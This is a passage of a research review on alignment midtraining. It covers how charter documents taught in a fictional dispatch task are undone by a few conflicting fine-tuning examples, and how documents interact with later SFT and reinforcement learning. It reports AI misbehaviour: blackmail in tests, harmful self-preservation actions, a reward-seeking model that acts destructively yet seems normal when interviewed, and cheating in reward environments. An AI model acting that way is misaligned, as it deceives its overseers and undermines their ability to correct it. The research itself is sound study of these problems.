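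3. In elicitation fine-tuning, they trained on 8,192 examples of the dispatcher's task. This stage trained only a small LoRA adapter and left the model's own weights frozen.

In the basic version of the third stage, every example is ambiguous, because both motives lead to the same answer. One example concerns a voyage of difficulty 4 that needs three sailors for five days. Kest is the only crew with a skill of at least 4, and it is also the cheapest, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next cheapest. The response names only Kest, so it doesn't show the dispatcher's reason. The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the two motives lead to different choices.

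### The effect of 164 examples

In other versions of the third stage, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with examples in which the motives conflict and the response follows one of them. The results below are for the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, after 190 million tokens of documents. Each cell gives the percentage of choices that followed the charter, then the percentage that went to the cheapest crew. The rest went to other crews or were unreadable.

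| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 favour profit | 164 favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| General text only | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

When later training did not settle the model's motive, the documents largely determined it. The charter documents raised charter-following from 37% to 90%. But after 164 examples that favoured profit, the same model followed the charter only 13% of the time, 8 percentage points more than the control. Increasing the charter documents from 190 million tokens to a billion raised this only to 17%. In the two smaller models that learned a motive from the documents (12 and 27 billion parameters), the charter documents gave essentially no protection against the profit examples.

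The preference instilled by the profit documents lasted somewhat better. Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversing in both directions, but after 164 examples that favoured the charter, the largest profit-trained model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the crew that fit the charter.

The 164 conflicting examples are only 2% of the set, but they are the only evidence about the motive. All of them point to profit rather than the charter, while the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. Responses make up about 2% of each example, so if the loss covers only responses, as is usual in SFT, the 164 examples supplied only about 4,000 training tokens per pass at most.

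Unlike the documents, these examples came last and had the same form as the test. The experiment can't show which of these advantages mattered more. Most of the benefit of midtraining also disappeared when 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous.

### Knowing the charter without following it

The model that had switched to profit still spoke well of the charter. Baines and colleagues compared it with the charter-trained model that had seen only ambiguous examples. They quizzed both on the charter's clauses, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed dilemmas from outside the invented world, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses. The two models differed only on the assignment task. They knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to prefer following rules to making a profit.

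A developer who checked such a model by interviewing it would therefore miss the change. Baines and colleagues compare this to a model that Qi and other researchers deliberately trained to seek reward. That model took destructive actions but seemed normal in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found a related gap. Models trained on documents about Claude's constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. The gap persisted even in the released model Claude Opus 4.5.

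In tests with the 27-billion-parameter model, telling it to act as an AI dispatcher or to follow the charter by name did not significantly restore its use of the charter. Only giving it the charter's full rules did. The 164 examples also made the largest model more sensitive to price. Before training on them, it followed the charter about as often regardless of how much more the charter's choice cost, but afterwards it followed the charter much less often as the extra cost rose.

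### Rules that the fine-tuning examples leave out

Developers can't demonstrate good conduct in every situation, so they hope documents will teach a model how to behave in those that fine-tuning leaves out. To test this, Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning examples that all followed the charter but never depended on two of its seven clauses. These were the limit of three trips a week and a tie-break in favour of crews with more deferrals.

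On the five clauses that the examples covered, models followed the charter almost perfectly with or without the documents. On the two that the examples did not cover, GLM-4.5-Air scored 53% with charter documents and 19% without them, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 37% with them and 26% without. The documents improved both models' scores, but neither model learned to follow these two clauses reliably.

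Part of the gain came from worked cases. About half of the documents contained one, showing how the rules lead to a decision in a specific case, and the rest described the rules and their purpose. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing clauses with descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In a simpler experiment with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, they removed the worked cases for every clause and fine-tuned on ambiguous examples. Charter-following was 22% without charter documents, 37% with descriptions alone and 65% with the usual mix.

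A second invented setting shows fine-tuning wearing away what a model had learned from documents. The documents described "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language. Fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of its rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, and left out four others, such as writing AND in capitals. The table gives the percentage of test answers that used the rules:

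| Model | Demonstrated rules, before fine-tuning | After 1,024 examples | Omitted rules, before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16.0 | 82.6 | 47.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7 | 87.7 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75.8 | 91.2 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 49.6 |

The fine-tuning examples did not contradict the omitted rules, so leaving a rule out was apparently enough to weaken it. Models forget languages and skills in a similar way, and replaying some of the Python 4 documents during fine-tuning might help here too. Baines and colleagues did not test this. Their fine-tuning set contained 10% general conversation but none of those documents.

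### When later training agrees with the documents

Documents can do much better when most of the later training supports them. In the model spec midtraining study by Li, Wichers and colleagues, described in the previous section, documents against self-preservation followed by supportive SFT greatly reduced harmful actions. Baines and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-32B and then reversed some of the SFT responses so that they opposed the documents. These are the rates of harmful actions:

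| SFT responses that oppose the documents | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The model did better with the documents than without them at every share of opposing examples tested. But when just 2% of the examples opposed the documents, its rate of harmful actions was five times as high, and at 20% the rate reached 67%, the same as in a model with neither the documents nor the special SFT. Qwen3-32B reached its own starting rate of 51% only when 80% of the examples opposed the documents.

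The documents gave more protection here than in the dispatch task, where the corresponding advantage at 2% was only 8 points. A likely reason is that the other 98% of examples here supported the documents, whereas most of the dispatch examples were neutral.

The original study reported a much flatter rise in harmful actions. Baines and colleagues attribute this to the original curve's starting point, which is near the maximum and leaves little room to rise. With no opposing examples, the original graph shows about 50% for the model with documents, but another result in the same paper gives 5% for the same condition. The lower figure is more credible, because the checkpoint that Li, Wichers and colleagues released scored 3% when Baines and colleagues tested it.

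Baines and colleagues also repeated the study's experiment on cheese preferences with six models. They wanted to know whether documents change what a model learns from fine-tuning or simply add an effect of their own. For a trait *T*, such as a preference for affordable things, they calculated

$$I=T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{SFT only}}-T_{\text{documents only}}+T_{\text{neither}}$$

*I* is zero if the separate effects of documents and SFT add up to their combined effect, and positive if the combined effect is larger. Across six models and two traits, six of the twelve values were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the largest interaction for pro-American views and none for affordability. The original data and scoring code were only partly available, so differences in method may explain some of this inconsistency.

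Midtraining can also be used to limit when a bad behaviour appears. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that went through special midtraining and were then fine-tuned on risky advice. They behaved much better than a comparison model that had skipped the midtraining, but adding an invented word to the system prompt made them behave about as badly as that model, so the midtraining had not removed the bad behaviour.

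### Reinforcement learning

The dispatch experiments produced weaker effects when Baines and colleagues replaced the third stage with reinforcement learning. They needed a model that could already reason, so they trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to Google's finished assistant. After SFT on ambiguous examples, this model followed the charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the model's lead over the control was 8 points.

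The reward was the same for either motive, so it did not favour profit. But the control models already tended to choose the cheapest crew, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened that tendency. When the model could reason before answering, the documents had a moderate effect that shrank slightly over 256 steps of reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

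Researchers at OpenAI found that effects on behaviour tended to disappear in a more realistic setting. They trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents from Tice and colleagues, without replay, then applied SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were written for, the model trained on aligned documents still did best and the one trained on misaligned documents worst, though the gaps were small. In tests of the models as agents, the average scores of these two and a model trained without the documents did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that adding the documents earlier might make the effects last longer, but did not test this.

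Kutasov and colleagues report the opposite result from Anthropic. They prepared four versions of a model in the company's smallest class, Claude Haiku. One had only general SFT, while the other three trained on documents about the constitution before different kinds of SFT. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness. The researchers' shorter account reports that the versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout, on tests of both harmful and admirable conduct.

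These results are compatible because the rewards differed. Anthropic's training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers, and the dispatch task rewarded choices that fitted either motive. Behaviour learned from documents seems to last when later training reinforces it and to fade when later training neither rewards nor penalises it. Kutasov and colleagues make no claim about training that conflicts with the documents, and they say their methods might not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

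### Whether models return to their pretraining

If models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, developers have a reason to teach good behaviour during that stage. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity. The paper distinguishes resistance, in which a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour, from rebound, in which the more thoroughly a model has been aligned, the faster it loses that alignment under opposing fine-tuning.

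Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. A model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits, so compression is another way of describing the next-token loss. Suppose that a model has trained on a large pretraining set *D*<sub>1</sub> and a small alignment set *D*<sub>2</sub>, and now trains on a very small third set *D*<sub>3</sub>. With *γ*<sub>1</sub> and *γ*<sub>2</sub> measuring how badly the model compresses the first two sets, Ji and colleagues derive

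$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

Θ means the two sides are proportional up to a bounded factor. If the pretraining set is a thousand times as large as the alignment set, the model's compression of the alignment set gets worse roughly a thousand times as fast as its compression of the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

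This result doesn't support early intervention in itself, because it contains the sizes of the datasets but not their order. The derivation treats the model as compressing all the data together, with each set weighted by its size:

$$p=\frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Enlarging the alignment set would change the result of this formula, but moving it to the beginning of training would not. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, likewise attributes the stronger influence of pretraining to its much greater volume of data. Tice and colleagues cite the same work as a reason to act during pretraining, but the theory equally supports using more data in a late stage.

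The experiments do not separate timing from size either. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected each one's answers. They then compared training an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers with the reverse. The reverse gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. But the margin ranged from almost nothing to about 0.1, and loss also depends on how predictable each set of answers is. The reverse training also led back to an earlier stage of SFT, not to the pretrained model.

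To test whether models rebound towards their pretrained behaviour, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first examples initially scored higher for positivity or safety, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline later slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models approaching their pretrained behaviour. However, the second round of training taught the opposite behaviour, so the models may have been learning from the new examples as well as returning to their pretrained behaviour.

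Rebound was also stronger in TinyLlama, a small open model, after pretraining on 3 trillion tokens than after 2 trillion. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' finding that long pretraining can make a model easier to damage. But longer pretraining both adds data and makes the final training a smaller share of the total, so this comparison can't show that early data has a special advantage.

The dispatch results are hard to explain by the amount of training data alone, since a few thousand response tokens outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. Models moved away from their default behaviour as well as back to it. The control model, for example, preferred the cheapest crew, but followed the charter 77% of the time after training on 164 charter examples. Recent training in the same form as the test can evidently overcome a much larger amount of earlier text.

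A better test of timing would train two models on the same amount of the same documents, one early and the other late, and then give both the same fine-tuning that conflicts with those documents. Feng and colleagues did something similar with music data and found that early exposure helped the model retain the skill. The closest evidence for behaviour comes from Tice and colleagues, who found that documents added late lost more of their effect during post-training but ended with about as much effect as documents used throughout. But they used fewer documents in the late condition, and their post-training was not designed to oppose what the documents taught.

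### How far the dispatch results apply

The dispatch task is a simple choice in an imaginary world, and its charter is arbitrary. A disposition such as honesty draws on ideas that occur throughout a model's pretraining text, so it might be harder to dislodge with 164 examples. It might also be harder to instil, because it could conflict with the model's existing habits.

The post-training was also light. The instruction tuning used about a tenth as many tokens as the full Olmo 3 process, and most of the models had no reinforcement learning. A commercial model goes through far more training, some of which might support the documents and some conflict with them. Baines and colleagues also trained most versions only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

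The adapter used in the third stage limited how the models could change. Training all the weights might have erased more of the effect of midtraining, but the researchers did not test this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses an adapter even for training on the documents, which teach Llama 3.1 8B about compassion for animals. Its researchers expect larger effects in the most advanced models, because open models have been less prone to broad changes in behaviour after narrow training.

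Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may also have better documents and methods than outside researchers can reproduce. Anthropic has used its methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. It combines documents with high-quality conversations and varied reinforcement learning environments. Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in the company's test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

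Documents don't fully explain this, since Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 trained directly on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. In separate experiments with Sonnet 4, fine-tuning on examples in which the assistant merely avoided the harmful action reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. Fine-tuning on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gave users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas reduced it to about 1%. The quality of the fine-tuning data can therefore matter a great deal, whatever documents the model trained on beforehand.

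Another approach is to train the desired conduct near the end, when less training remains to undo it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, did this at OpenAI by rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in subjects outside the training, and say that the gains "persist under adversarial pressure". A company that keeps its model private can decide which training comes last. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can add another stage, and the dispatch experiments suggest that a small one could be enough to undo the conduct.
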